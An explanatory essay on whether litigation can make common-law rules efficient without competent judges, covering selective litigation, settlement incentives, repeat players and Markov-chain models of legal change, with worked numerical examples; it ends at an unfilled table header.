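# Whether Litigation Can Improve Law Without Competent Judges

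## How court cases change rules, and what the question asks

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts make much of the law as they decide cases. This judge-made law is called the common law, and most of the rest is statutes, which legislatures pass. Economists and legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether the common law improves over time and what would make it improve. Some held that judges improve it because they try to. Others thought litigation would weed out bad rules even if judges did not know which rules were bad, because people have more reason to go to court over a bad rule than a good one.

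### From a dispute to a precedent

Suppose a driver hits a pedestrian, who breaks a leg and sues the driver for compensation. If the case reaches judgment, the judge does two jobs at once. In *Adjudication as a Private Good*, Landes and Posner (1978) described these as resolving the dispute, by deciding whether someone broke a rule, and creating rules as a by-product. The rules come mostly from the judge's written opinion, which lawyers read to predict how courts will decide similar cases. Later judges ordinarily follow the ruling, which is then called a precedent. The two jobs don't always go together. Legislatures create rules without resolving anyone's dispute, and a jury can settle a dispute, but its verdict doesn't create a precedent.

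Precedent does not bind judges completely. A judge who hears a challenge to a rule can uphold or overturn it, and if judges never overturned rules, the common law would not change. But a judge who thinks a rule is foolish has to wait until somebody brings a lawsuit that challenges it. Miceli (2010), in *Judicial versus "Natural" Selection of Legal Rules*, points out that even the US Supreme Court, which can turn cases away, does not control the pool of cases it picks from.

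How long a rule lasts therefore depends on two chances. Its litigation rate is the chance that someone challenges it in court in a given period, such as a year. Its overturning probability is the chance that a judge who hears a challenge replaces the rule.

Most disputes never reach a judgment. Landes and Posner wrote in 1978 that most cases in the public courts, civil and criminal, ended in settlement, which they explained by the higher cost of a trial. Suppose the pedestrian claims $10,000, both sides think the pedestrian has a 50% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each of them $1,000. On average, a trial would then gain the pedestrian $4,000 and cost the driver $6,000, so both would be better off settling for any amount between those figures.

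The two sides go to court when the plaintiff expects to gain more than the defendant expects to lose. Optimism can cause this. If the pedestrian puts the chance of winning at 80% while the driver still puts it at 50%, the pedestrian expects to gain $7,000 from a trial and the driver expects to lose $6,000, so no settlement will satisfy both. Hidden information can also lead to a trial. *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits* (Miceli 2008) models a defendant who does not know how large the victim's loss is and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Victims with small losses accept the offer, and those with large losses go to trial.

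Settled cases "can have no effect on the state of the law", Miceli writes. No judge has upheld or overturned a rule, and there is no opinion for a later court to follow. So only a minority of disputes shape the common law. They are not a random sample, because whether the parties settle depends on what they know, what a trial would cost them and what they stand to win.

### What makes a rule good

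The usual measure of a good rule in this literature is efficiency. The efficient rule is the available rule with the lowest total cost to everyone affected, whoever bears it. For accidents, Miceli adds up the cost of taking care, the harm from accidents that still happen and the cost of litigation. Damages that a driver pays to a pedestrian don't change the total, because the pedestrian gains what the driver loses.

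The simplest comparison is between two rules. Under strict liability, as Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, defines it, an injurer must always pay for the harm that he causes in an accident. Under no liability he never pays. (There is also negligence, under which he pays only if he took less care than the courts demand. Miceli's 2008 model leaves it out so that a judge has just two rules to choose between.)

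Miceli's 2010 paper gives an example in which an injurer can prevent an accident by spending $100, which we can think of as a brake repair. Without the repair, there is a one-in-four chance of an accident that does $500 of harm, an average of $125. Under no liability, a self-interested driver skips the repair because the harm falls on somebody else. Under strict liability, he would have to pay for the harm, so he spends $100 on the brakes to avoid $125 in expected damages. Strict liability is the good rule here because the total cost is $100, compared with $125 under no liability.

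If the harm falls to $300, the expected harm is $75, which is less than the brakes cost, so the driver skips the repair under either rule. Accident costs are then the same under both rules, but strict liability adds the expense of lawsuits, so no liability is now the good rule.

The ranking also depends on what the victim can do to prevent the harm. Feldman and Frost (1998), in *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort Liability Rules*, take an expected harm of $100 that the defendant could prevent for $30 and the plaintiff for $25. With no liability, the plaintiff would bear the loss, so he spends the $25. With strict liability, he leaves prevention to the defendant, who spends $30. No liability is therefore $5 cheaper, but strict liability would be $5 cheaper if the two prevention costs were swapped. To pick the better rule, a judge needs to know what prevention would cost each side, as well as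 the legal fees.

Efficiency is a contested standard. The legal scholar Richard Posner, who did the most to bring it into the study of law, used the term to mean the greatest total willingness to pay across society, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Economic Analysis of Law*. Later authors have sometimes meant Pareto efficiency, where any change that helps one person hurts another. Many people would rather judge accident law by whether it treats victims fairly.

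The models of legal change apply even if that argument is never settled. Miceli's 2010 paper uses two rules, labeled 1 and 2, each with a litigation rate and a chance of replacement, and cost does not appear in the algebra. Someone who ranks rules by fairness can use the same equations, as long as the ranking stays fixed while the process runs. But the reason for expecting bad rules to attract more lawsuits does not carry over. A rule that wastes a lot of money gives somebody a financial motive to fight it, while an unfair rule may not, or may hurt mainly people who cannot afford to sue.

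### Noise, bias and ignorance

Judges can fall short in several ways, and these do different things to the law.

A noisy judge makes random errors. For example, a judge who overturns 60% of the bad rules that come before her and 40% of the good ones gets four rulings in ten wrong, but over many cases her rulings still improve the law. The extreme case is a coin-flipper, who overturns good and bad rules equally often.

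A biased judge favours one side, or one rule, regardless of its merits. A judge who sympathises with defendants and nearly always replaces strict liability with no liability will be right in the $300 case above and wrong in the $500 case, but the merits of the cases will have had no bearing on either decision. Depoorter and Rubin (2016), in *Judge-Made Law and the Common Law Process*, survey extensive research linking American judges' political leanings to their votes, with a stronger link in areas such as civil rights than in tax or securities law. They also describe experiments in which judges showed many of the same mental biases as lay people. In one, learning what a party had demanded at a settlement conference moved the judges' own assessments of damages towards that amount.

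A judge may also be careful and impartial but not know which rule is better. Rubin (1998), in *Judge Made Law*, reports two versions of this objection. Mario Rizzo argued that judges would need an excessive amount of information to achieve efficiency. Rubin replied that this might count against efficiency claims throughout economics. Gillian Hadfield argued that judges see a biased sample of the disputes that could arise, and that the sample depends on the rules already in force. More effort by judges would not obviously correct that bias.

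The direction of the law depends on whether a judge is informative, meaning that he or she overturns bad rules more often than good ones across many questions. The noisy judge with the 60% and 40% rates is informative. The coin-flipper is not, and neither is a scrupulous judge whose evidence is unrelated to the merits of the rules. Whether biased judges are informative depends on how strong the bias is and whether anything else influences their decisions.

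### Markov chains

Most of the formal work on this question treats the law as a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state. For example, suppose an office printer is either working or broken each day. If it works today, there is a 10% chance that it will be broken tomorrow. If it is broken today, there is a 30% chance that it will be fixed by tomorrow. That chance is the same whether it broke down yesterday or last month.

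Suppose 400 offices have such printers, all working on the first day. On average 40 break overnight, which leaves 360. The next night 36 of those break and repairers fix 12 of the broken ones, which leaves 336. The number keeps falling, more and more slowly, towards 300. It levels off there because 10% of 300 working printers is 30 breakdowns a day and 30% of 100 broken printers is 30 repairs a day. If all 400 had started out broken, the number would have climbed to the same 300. The long-run share of working printers is therefore three quarters, and it depends only on the daily chances of breakdown and repair, not on how many printers worked at the start. Each printer keeps breaking and getting fixed, and works about three days in four.

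Jurisdictions, such as the American states, take the place of the printers, and each has either the good or the bad rule in force. A jurisdiction switches rules when someone challenges the current one and a judge overturns it, so the chance of a switch is the litigation rate times the overturning probability. If a rule has a 10% chance of being challenged in a given year and a challenge has a 50% chance of succeeding, the jurisdiction has a 5% chance of switching that year. The long-run share of the good rule is the fraction of jurisdictions that have it once switches from good to bad are as frequent as switches from bad to good.

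Miceli notes that a Markov process keeps the judges' chances of replacing each rule constant over time. Real judges may learn from experience, and they may defer more to a rule that has stood for a century than to one made last year, but the simplest models leave out both possibilities.

### How the question arose

The economist Friedrich Hayek had argued by 1960 that judge-made law was better than statute law, but Posner turned the idea into a research programme. In *Economic Analysis of Law*, first published in 1973, and in related writings, he went through one common-law doctrine after another, relying on his own sense of the costs and benefits, and concluded that the common law was efficient. Rubin observes that whether a doctrine is efficient often depends on costs that nobody has measured, so if Posner misjudged their size, some of the rules he approved may be inefficient.

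Posner also needed to explain how the rules had become efficient, and he credited the judges. The system shields them from personal interest and pressure groups, and they have few tools for moving wealth from one group to another. Since they can do little about how the pie is sliced, he wrote, "they might as well concentrate on increasing its size". Many economists found this explanation weak because it amounts to saying that judges have a taste for efficiency, and economists do not like to explain behaviour by tastes. Posner himself wrote in 1993 that the difficulty of explaining judges' behaviour in economic terms was an embarrassment to the field.

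In 1977 the economist Paul Rubin and the legal scholar George Priest, in back-to-back articles in the *Journal of Legal Studies*, tried to rely on litigants' incentives instead of judges' aims. They argued that inefficient rules cost people more, so people will take them to trial more often, and judges will have more occasions to replace them. This tendency of bad rules to face more challenges than good ones became known as selective litigation. In 1978 Posner and his colleague William Landes concluded that this literature had overstated the common law's tendency to produce efficient rules. They called their finding disappointing because they still believed that many common-law rules were efficient and now had no mechanism to explain why.

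Cooter and Kornhauser (1980) used a Markov chain to study the question in their title, *Can Litigation Improve the Law without the Help of Judges?* They found that good and bad rules generally continue to coexist, though selective litigation raises the share of good ones.

The positions since then differ on two questions. The first is whether bad rules are litigated more often than good ones. If *a*<sub>G</sub> and *a*<sub>B</sub> are the litigation rates of the good and the bad rule, litigation is selective when *a*<sub>B</sub> is greater than *a*<sub>G</sub>. The second is whether judges' rulings carry information about which rule is better. If *q*<sub>G</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> are the overturning probabilities, judges are informative when *q*<sub>B</sub> is greater than *q*<sub>G</sub>. Posner's original account requires informative judges. Rubin and Priest hoped that selective litigation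 would be enough, provided that judges were not actively biased against efficiency. Either condition can hold without the other, since litigants might bring one bad rule after another before judges who rule at random, and excellent judges might wait years for a challenge that nobody has a reason to bring.

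## Whether litigants single out bad rules by themselves

Two sides who agree on the odds of winning a lawsuit have no reason to go to trial over the damages alone, since settling saves them legal fees. In Paul Rubin's 1977 article, they may still go to trial over the rule, because a company that expects more disputes of the same kind cares about the precedent as well as the damages. The case goes to trial if the challenger's expected gain from a new rule exceeds the defender's expected loss by more than the two sides would save together by settling.

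### Rubin's argument in numbers

In a hypothetical city, buses and delivery vans keep colliding in the same way. The delivery firms could prevent these collisions more cheaply than the bus companies, but the present rule makes the bus companies bear the loss. A bus company and a delivery firm are disputing one collision. The rule will cost the bus company $100,000 in future cases and save the delivery firm $60,000, so it wastes $40,000. The two can't fix this with a private agreement, because most of their future collisions will be with other firms. A trial would cost them $16,000 in total, and the judge decides by flipping a coin, so she overturns half of the rules that come before her.

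The bus company expects to gain $50,000 from a challenge (half of $100,000), and the delivery firm expects to lose $30,000 (half of $60,000). If each side's lawyers would charge $8,000 for a trial, the bus company will not drop its challenge for less than $42,000, and the delivery firm will not pay more than $38,000. They cannot settle, because the $20,000 difference between the expected gain and the expected loss is more than the trial's total cost of $16,000.

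If the judge upholds the rule, the parties to the next collision face the same choice and go to trial again. The bad rule has only a one in 32 chance of surviving five trials. Once a judge overturns it, the delivery firm is the one with a reason to challenge the new rule. But the firm expects to gain only $30,000 from a challenge, and the bus company expects to lose $50,000. The difference is now minus $20,000, so they settle, and would do so even if trials were free. The good rule therefore stays in force, even though the judge cannot tell it from the bad one.

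More generally, suppose a bad rule costs one side *x* and saves the other side *y*, where *x* is greater than *y*. A challenge succeeds with probability *q*, and a trial costs the two sides *c* in total. The parties take the bad rule to trial if *q*(*x* − *y*) is greater than *c*. For the good rule, the left-hand side becomes *q*(*y* − *x*), which is negative, so they don't take it to trial.

Some bad rules survive by the same arithmetic. With an even chance of success and trial costs of $16,000, nobody challenges a rule that wastes less than $32,000. If judges grow attached to the collision rule and the chance of overturning it drops to 30%, a challenge is worth only $12,000 to the two sides together, so they settle. Rubin (1982), in *Common Law and Statute Law*, accepted that an entrenched rule gives people less reason to sue, and expected those who dislike it to lobby the legislature instead.

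Rubin's result also requires both sides to be repeat players, meaning they expect to be in similar disputes again. For a party that doesn't expect this, the $100,000 or $60,000 stake in the precedent drops to zero. The table gives the challenger's expected gain minus the defender's expected loss, in thousands of dollars, which must be more than 16 for the case to go to trial.

| Who expects future cases | Challenge to the bad rule | Challenge to the good rule | Rule that prevails |
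|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 50 − 30 = 20, trial | 30 − 50 = −20, settlement | Good |
| Only the bus company | 50 − 0 = 50, trial | 0 − 50 = −50, settlement | Good |
| Only the delivery firm | 0 − 30 = −30, settlement | 30 − 0 = 30, trial | Bad |
| Neither side | 0 − 0 = 0, settlement | 0 − 0 = 0, settlement | Whichever is in force |

When only the delivery firm is a repeat player, it settles every case that might threaten the bad rule and litigates against the good rule until a judge overturns it, so litigation singles out the good rule instead of the bad one.

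Some fields do have repeat players on both sides. Few drivers expect another accident, but Rubin pointed out that their insurers expect many, and that an insurer is as likely to be on one side of a given type of case as on the other. An insurer with equal numbers of bus companies and delivery firms among its customers would bear half of the $100,000 loss and receive half of the $60,000 gain, so the bad rule would cost it $20,000. If insurers like this cover both parties, each expects to gain $10,000 from a trial, for the same total of $20,000 as before. Rubin found some support in a study by Elisabeth Landes, in which accident rates rose in American states that replaced the older liability system with no-fault insurance. He admitted that this was evidence against one alternative and did not prove the older system efficient.

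### Larger stakes and larger budgets

In George Priest's 1977 article, litigants have no interest in precedent and go to trial because they disagree about the odds. If the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 70% and the defendant puts it at 50%, their estimates of what the case is worth differ by a fifth of the stake. With trial costs of $16,000, they will settle unless the stake is above $80,000. Priest argued that bad rules raise the stakes because people take too little care under them and accidents do more harm. If the typical loss is $100,000 under the bad rule and $60,000 under the good one, only the typical case under the bad rule goes to trial. Landes and Posner noted that this works only if legal spending rises more slowly than the stakes.

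The brake-repair example fits Priest's argument only in the $500 version. In that version, accidents happen only under the bad rule, so that rule leads to more disputes. In the $300 version, accidents are equally frequent and severe under both rules, so larger accident losses cannot explain why the bad rule is litigated more often.

Priest thought his mechanism did not depend on what judges wanted. Fon, Parisi and Depoorter (2005) summarise him in *Litigation, Judicial Path-Dependence, and Legal Change* as holding that efficient rules would emerge even if judges were hostile to them.

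Soon afterwards, John Goodman let the parties' spending affect who wins. The side with more to gain will hire better lawyers and commission more research. Suppose each side spends in proportion to its stake and wins in proportion to its share of the spending. If the bus company has $100,000 at stake and the delivery firm has $60,000, the bus company would win 62.5% of its challenges to the bad rule, and the delivery firm would win 37.5% of its challenges to the good one. Goodman's argument therefore concerns the overturning probabilities, *q*<sub>B</sub> and *q*<sub>G</sub>, and would work even if litigants challenged both rules equally often. A judge who knew nothing about efficiency would still overturn the bad rule more often than the good one, because she would follow the better brief, but she would follow it just as readily if the side favoring the bad rule had more money.

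### When a lawsuit strengthens a bad rule

In the collision example, a failed challenge costs the bus company only its legal fees. Landes and Posner thought this was the weak point of Rubin's model, in which a ruling for the bad rule left the law unchanged but a single ruling for the good rule displaced every earlier precedent. They doubted that one opinion could undo a hundred earlier ones, and they assumed instead that each ruling shifts the balance of precedents slightly, by the same amount in either direction.

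This changes which cases go to trial. Suppose a ruling for the good rule would save the two sides a combined $40,000 and a ruling for the bad rule would cost them the same amount. If *p* is the chance that the judge favours the good rule, a trial is worth (2*p* − 1) × $40,000 to them before legal fees. That is zero when *p* is 50% and minus $16,000 when *p* is 30%. If a trial costs them $16,000, they go to trial only when *p* is above 70%, so the precedents must already strongly favour the good rule. Where the precedents favour the bad rule, people obey it, bear its costs and settle their disputes.

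So litigants would challenge good rules more often than bad ones, the reverse of what Rubin expected. Landes and Posner still agreed with him that the law would improve on average, as long as both sides had large and similar stakes in future cases. Courts would strengthen good rules by repeatedly confirming them, while bad rules would stay as they were. Landes and Posner also suspected that bad rules lay dormant only because of the assumption that the parties agree on the odds of winning. Lawyers find it harder to predict how a court will treat an old precedent, so the parties should eventually disagree about a dormant rule and take it back to court.

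Landes and Posner criticised Priest's argument more strongly. Even if he is right that bad rules attract more lawsuits, judges who follow precedent will confirm the bad rule in most of them, so frequent litigation will entrench it faster. Landes and Posner illustrated this with a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the precedents wholly favour the good rule. Half of all areas of law start with an average of 0.25 and the other half with 0.75. The first group, which has more litigation, falls to 0.125, while the second rises only to 0.80, so the overall average drops from 0.5 to about 0.46. They chose the figures to show the direction of the effect and did not estimate them from cases.

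Looking back in 1998, Rubin conceded that the possibility of strengthening a precedent "greatly weakens the evolutionary pressures for efficiency". He also reported that in 1983 Parsons had combined Priest's point with Landes and Posner's to argue that the common law tends towards rules that cause too many accidents.

How much this weakens the optimists' case depends on how rulings change the law. Rubin's model roughly fits a supreme court that abolishes a doctrine in one judgment, while a vague standard that lawyers piece together from hundreds of appeals is closer to Landes and Posner's model. They thought most legal change was gradual, and their earlier study of citations had found that American precedents lost their value slowly.

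### Who can organise a challenge

The argument so far has assumed that both sides have similar stakes in future cases, but often they don't. Landes and Posner considered accidents at railway crossings, where the railway expects many more accidents and an injured driver expects none. If precedents lean only slightly against the railway, it can spend enough on a case to make victory likely, take it to trial and shift the law in its favour. If they lean heavily against it, even a lot of spending won't help, so it will settle. The same reasoning applies to government agencies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition and consumer law, might do best to build up favourable precedents by pursuing small firms that have little reason to fight.

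In 1982 the economist Jack Hirshleifer generalised the point, arguing that the law will come to favour whichever group can most easily organise and pay for litigation, whether or not its preferred rule is efficient. Rubin later called this perhaps the most useful and influential criticism of this family of models.

By then Rubin had adopted it himself. His main historical case was English nuisance law, which governs smoke, smells and other harm that one landowner causes another. In the early nineteenth century both sides were usually landowners with similar interests, and victims could easily get a court order to stop the nuisance. By the end of the century the polluters were mostly industrial firms and the victims were mostly individuals, and the precedents had come to favour the firms. Suppose pollution costs 100 households $1,000 each and saves a factory $60,000. A household with an even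 chance of winning expects to gain $500, which would not pay for a lawyer. If the rule favoured the households, the factory would expect to gain $30,000 by challenging it at the same odds. Rubin was not sure that the change in English law was inefficient, since people may have accepted the smoke in return for industry, but the factories would have prevailed whether it was or not.

Rubin thought the same reasoning applied to monopolies, because each customer loses less from high prices than the monopolist gains. He also used it to explain why judge-made law had looked better than legislation. In the nineteenth century groups were expensive to organise, so most of the pressure on both courts and legislatures came from individuals with similar interests. Cheaper communication later let unions, trade associations and campaign groups form, and these groups put pressure on both institutions. Rubin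 examined six cases in which, according to the legal scholar Richard Epstein, American courts had wrongly struck down contract terms as unconscionable. Outside organisations had filed briefs in four of them.

Organising can also correct the imbalance. The 100 households could share the cost of one lawsuit, or an environmental group could bring it for them, and the whole $100,000 would then count against the factory's $60,000. Rubin thought American environmental legislation had probably done more good than harm for this reason, although he considered much of it badly designed. He saw no general reason to expect organised groups to push the law towards efficiency or away from it.

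Even a well-organised litigant keeps only part of what a better rule is worth. The bus company pays for its own trial, but every other bus company in the city benefits from the precedent, so each has a reason to wait for another to sue. The economists Robert Cooter and Daniel Rubinfeld made this objection and added that litigants care about winning money from others as much as about eliminating waste. Suppose a rule change would take $100 from each of 1,000 customers and give the $100,000 to one bank. There would be no overall saving, but with an even chance of success the bank would expect to gain $50,000 from a challenge, and no single customer would have enough at stake to resist. The collision rule wastes $40,000, but a trial over it gives the parties a joint gain of only $20,000.

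### Choosing the court and the case

Plaintiffs often have some choice of where to sue. In a 2003 model by Vincy Fon and Francesco Parisi, which Fon and colleagues summarise, judges differ in how willing they are to extend legal remedies, and plaintiffs with marginal claims file them before the more willing judges. Those judges therefore get more chances to set precedents, and remedies expand steadily. This happens even if nobody cares about precedent and plaintiffs are just trying to win, so the trend has no particular connection with which rule is better.

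The 2005 paper deals with legal systems such as Louisiana's, where a long run of similar rulings carries authority but a single ruling does not. A plaintiff sues only if the expected award is greater than the expected cost. Suppose winning would bring $30,000 and losing would cost $10,000, apart from legal fees. Without fees, suing would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 25%. But plaintiffs whose chances are between 25% and 50% lose most of their cases, and a majority of losses counts against later plaintiffs with the same kind of claim. The remedy therefore shrinks even though each plaintiff sued sensibly. Fees of $10,000 would raise the minimum chance to 50% and keep those weak cases out of court. Here too, the direction of the law depends on the size of the awards and penalties, whatever the merits of the rule.

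Campaigning organisations such as the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, which fought racial segregation in the American South, look for clients whose cases are likely to produce the precedent they want. *Hard Cases Make Bad Law?* (Shahshahani 2021) examines whether this practice helps or harms the law, and reaches a conclusion more favourable to the campaigners than one might expect.

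In the simplest version of the model, a rule is a point on a line from 0 to 1, the best rule is at 0.5, and the court sets the rule wherever the case before it lies. If cases arrive at random, the rule is on average 0.25 away from the best one. Suppose a campaigner who wants the rule at 0.8 may reject one case, and the court must then take the next one. She will reject any case below 0.46, because a random replacement would probably be closer to her goal. This removes the cases near 0, which are bad for everyone, and the average error falls to about 0.24, so a campaigner with quite extreme views has improved the law slightly.

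More power to reject cases can reverse the effect. If she can reject as many as she likes, she will wait for one very close to 0.8, and the error rises towards 0.3. A campaigner who wants 0.7 does less harm, because even if the court adopts that rule, it is only 0.2 from the best one. Shahshahani's result therefore supports selection by litigants as long as they have limited control over which cases reach court, or aims that are not too far from the public interest. The fuller version of the model lets a court depart from the facts of a case and choose the best rule, but it assumes that the court already knows what that rule is, which is a lot to assume when the question is whether litigation can replace competent judges.

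### Better-informed litigants and contracts

The arguments about stakes leave out what litigants know. Priest himself had second thoughts, and by 1980 he argued that the disputes most likely to reach judgment are the ones that could go either way, since the parties settle the clear ones. Each side would then be about equally likely to win, and new rulings would not push the law in any predictable direction.

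*Information, Litigation, and Common Law Evolution* (Hylton 2005) argues that when one side knows more than the other, the cases that reach judgment are no longer toss-ups. Suppose a patient sues a doctor for $100,000 without knowing whether the doctor was careless. Half of the doctors in such cases were careless, the court gets one verdict in five wrong, and a trial would cost $20,000 in total. The patient expects to win $50,000. A careful doctor has a 20% chance of losing and knows it, so he expects to pay $20,000 in damages. The $30,000 gap between their expectations is larger than the trial costs, so he goes to court. A careless doctor expects to pay $80,000, so he settles.

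Courts therefore see a disproportionate number of careful doctors, and their rulings come to contain many examples of acceptable treatment. Hylton suggests that this may be how American courts came to judge doctors by the customs of their profession, which he thinks is probably an efficient standard. His explanation resembles Friedrich Hayek's older idea that the common law collects knowledge scattered among private people. Hylton also cites a 1990 study by Theodore Eisenberg, in which plaintiffs won 25% of the product-liability cases that depended on the manufacturer's conduct, about which the manufacturer usually knows more, and 57% of those based on a contract.

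But Hylton assumes that courts do better than chance. If they got half their verdicts wrong, careful and careless doctors would both expect to pay $50,000, and neither would have more reason than the other to go to trial. The parties' knowledge affects the law only because courts can partly recognise it. The model also sorts defendants by whether they met a standard. This can help define a vague standard, but it doesn't make people challenge bad standards more often than good ones. Plaintiffs' lawyers who know a local judge's prejudices will also win cases that an outsider would have settled, and Hylton expects inefficient rules to result, at least until defendants learn of the prejudices too.

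Contracts provide another partial defence against bad rules. The economist Yoram Barzel's *The Economic Role of the Common Law* traces disputes to the cost of measuring what people exchange. If buyers and sellers knew every attribute of every item, they would have no ownership disputes for courts to settle. Disputes arise because measurement is expensive, but the parties to a contract can decide in advance who bears some of the risks. For example, a photographer whose pictures are irreplaceable can warn the laboratory and pay extra for special care, whatever the legal rule on lost film.

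In Landes and Posner's analysis, a company that can contract around a rule has less to fear from a precedent that makes the rule worse. In the earlier case, one ruling would either save the two sides $40,000 or cost them $40,000, with even odds. If they already avoid the rule by contract, the unfavourable ruling costs them nothing further, so a trial has an expected value of $20,000 instead of zero and they go ahead. The rule still improves only if judges are more likely than not to favour the better version. When a rule is so bad that one ruling could not make it worth using, the parties keep contracting around it instead of litigating, so it remains law but does little harm.

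Contracting parties can sometimes choose their court as well. Medieval merchants had their own courts, and the English royal courts later won their business by adopting much of merchant law. Landes and Posner argue that the royal courts could not have won it by favouring plaintiffs, because merchants would have stopped trading with anyone who used a biased court. The law professor Todd Zywicki calls Rubin's and Priest's theories "demand-side" accounts and adds a supply side. Hylton reports Zywicki's view that competition for litigants drove English courts towards efficient law while their income depended on how many cases they attracted. This does not help the victim of a road accident, who has no contract with the driver and did not choose a court beforehand.

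### Cheaper legal work

Lower legal costs make trials more likely, and AI may lower them a good deal. *AI and the law* (Thompson 2024) cites a 2023 study in which AI models far weaker than today's sped up legal tasks by 12–32%. Suppose a pedestrian claims $10,000 from a driver and puts the chance of winning at 65%, while the driver puts it at 50%. Their estimates of the expected award then differ by $1,500. If a trial would cost them $2,000 in total, which is more than that difference, they settle, but if AI cuts the cost by 30%, to $1,400, they go to court.

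Thompson argues that the effect will differ between areas of law. AI makes it cheaper to write detailed contracts, which prevent some disputes, but it also makes lawsuits cheaper, which reduces the need for such detail. The net effect on litigation in contract and property law is therefore uncertain. Accident victims and injurers rarely have contracts with each other, so Thompson expects more trials in accident law and, following Rubin and Priest, faster progress towards efficient rules. Thompson does not test this theoretical prediction against court filings.

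More trials would not necessarily mean more selective litigation. If a 32% saving in time became a 32% saving in fees, the $16,000 trial in the earlier examples would cost about $10,900. In Rubin's model this would help, because rules that waste as little as $22,000 would be worth challenging, down from $32,000, and the good rule would still never go to court. In the example of Priest's argument, a $12,000 disagreement, previously too small to bring the good rule to trial, would now be enough, so litigants would challenge both rules. The law would change faster, but litigation would single out bad rules less, or not at all.

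Cheaper lawsuits could also bring more of the long-shot claims that Fon and colleagues describe, which plaintiffs mostly lose. They could help either side of an unequal contest: a household that could not afford a lawyer may be able to sue the factory, but a factory with hundreds of similar disputes can also contest more of them. However, Thompson mentions that AI may be able to predict verdicts, which would affect how optimistic the parties are. Parties who trust the same prediction have less to disagree about and more reason to settle.

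### What decides whether bad rules attract more challenges

The settlement condition can also cover litigants whose stakes are unequal and only part of their side's total. Let *x* now be the total that a bad rule costs everyone on one side of a type of dispute, and *y* the total that it saves everyone on the other. The litigant on the first side bears a share *s* of *x*, and its opponent receives a share *t* of *y*. If they agree on the odds and a failed challenge does not strengthen the rule, they take the bad rule to trial when *q*(*sx* − *ty*) is greater than *c*, and the good rule when *q*(*ty* − *sx*) is greater than *c*.

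With *x* at $100,000 and *y* at $60,000, litigation can favour the good rule only if *s* is more than 60% of *t*. A single household that bears 1% of the cost of pollution is far below that threshold against a factory that receives all of the savings, but an association that represents all the households is well above it. The absolute size of the shares also matters. If ten bus companies and ten delivery firms each have a tenth of their side's stake, the ratio is high enough, but a challenge is worth only $2,000 to any two of them and the bad rule never reaches court.

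More disputes go to trial when the parties disagree about the odds of winning, under both good and bad rules. Whether *a*<sub>B</sub> is then greater than *a*<sub>G</sub> depends on whether the bad rule raises the amount in dispute, as it does when it leads people to neglect their brakes, and on whether trial costs are high enough to keep smaller disputes out of court. If each ruling entrenches the rule it applies, even people who suffer badly under a rule may prefer not to challenge it.

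So *a*<sub>B</sub> probably exceeds *a*<sub>G</sub> in some areas of law and not in others. This is most likely in disputes between businesses or insurers that could be on either side next time, and unlikely in pollution and consumer claims unless somebody organises the victims. Landes and Posner suggested testing this by comparing the rules on railway-crossing accidents with the rules on collisions between ships. They expected the shipping rules to be more efficient, since both shipowners in a collision have future collisions to think about.

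## Why the law stalls when judges decide at random

In Rubin's collision example, the good rule lasts indefinitely because neither side has a reason to take it to trial. Most good rules are less secure, because parties who disagree about their chances will go to court over good rules as well as bad ones, and a judge who flips a coin will overturn a challenged rule half the time. Cooter and Kornhauser studied how the law changes when good rules are sometimes challenged too. They assumed that judges don't lean towards good or bad rules, so any improvement has to come from the litigants.

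Their model is fairly elaborate, but Miceli's 2010 paper reduces it to two rules, and that version is enough to show why the law stops improving.

### From one year to the next

Suppose 400 jurisdictions all start with the bad rule. Each year litigants challenge the bad rule in 30% of the jurisdictions that have it and the good rule in 10% of those that have it, and every judge flips a coin. In the first year litigants bring 120 challenges, and judges overturn the bad rule in 60 of them. In the second year litigants challenge the bad rule in 102 of the remaining 340 jurisdictions, and judges replace it in 51. But litigants also challenge the good rule in six of the 60 jurisdictions that had adopted it, and judges bring the bad rule back in three. The good rule is now in force in 108 jurisdictions.

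After that the gains shrink. The good rule reaches about 146 jurisdictions after three years, 268 after ten and 297 after twenty, and it levels off at 300. At that point, litigants challenge each rule 30 times a year. Each year judges replace 15 bad rules with good ones and 15 good rules with bad ones, so the totals stay the same while individual jurisdictions keep switching.

The law stalls because the spread of the good rule changes which cases come to court. In the first year every lawsuit attacks a bad rule, so a random ruling can improve the law but can't make it worse. Later, more and more lawsuits attack good rules, and a judge who decides at random strikes down the good rule in half of them. Once 300 jurisdictions have the good rule, half of all lawsuits attack it, even though each bad rule is still three times as likely to be challenged as each good one. Someone who only counted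 the cases at that point would not see that litigants target bad rules.

### The long-run odds

The same calculation works for any litigation rates and any judges. Let *g* be the share of jurisdictions that have the good rule at the start of a year. The share at the end of the year is

*g*′ = *g*(1 − *a*<sub>G</sub>) + *g* *a*<sub>G</sub>(1 − *q*<sub>G</sub>) + (1 − *g*) *a*<sub>B</sub> *q*<sub>B</sub>

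The first term covers jurisdictions where nobody challenged the good rule. The second covers those where somebody did and the judge upheld it. The third covers those that had the bad rule until a judge overturned it. The first two terms add up to *g* − *g* *a*<sub>G</sub> *q*<sub>G</sub>, so over the year the share changes by

*g*′ − *g* = (1 − *g*) *a*<sub>B</sub> *q*<sub>B</sub> − *g* *a*<sub>G</sub> *q*<sub>G</sub>

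This is the share of jurisdictions that gain the good rule minus the share that lose it. In the long run the two balance and the change is zero. Rearranging gives

*g* / (1 − *g*) = (*a*<sub>B</sub> / *a*<sub>G</sub>) × (*q*<sub>B</sub> / *q*<sub>G</sub>)

The left-hand side is the long-run odds of the good rule, meaning the number of jurisdictions with the good rule for each one with the bad rule. The first factor on the right measures how selective the litigants are, and the second measures how informative the judges' decisions are. The second factor is 1 when judges flip coins, so the odds in the example are 0.3/0.1, or 3 to 1, which means 75% of jurisdictions have the good rule.

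The result also makes sense for a single jurisdiction. A good rule has a 5% chance of falling each year, so it lasts 20 years on average. A bad rule has a 15% chance, so it lasts a little under seven years on average. A jurisdiction that alternates between the two therefore has the good rule three quarters of the time.

Suppose judges overturn 80% of the bad rules that come before them and 20% of the good ones. The second factor rises from 1 to 4, which raises the odds to 12 to 1 and the good rule's share to 92%. A good rule now lasts 50 years on average and a bad one about four. The table shows the long-run share of the good rule for these judges, for judges who flip coins, and for noisy judges who overturn 60% of bad rules and 40% of good ones.

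| Litigants' behaviour | Coin-flippers | 60% and 40% judges | 80% and 20% judges |
|---|---|---|---|
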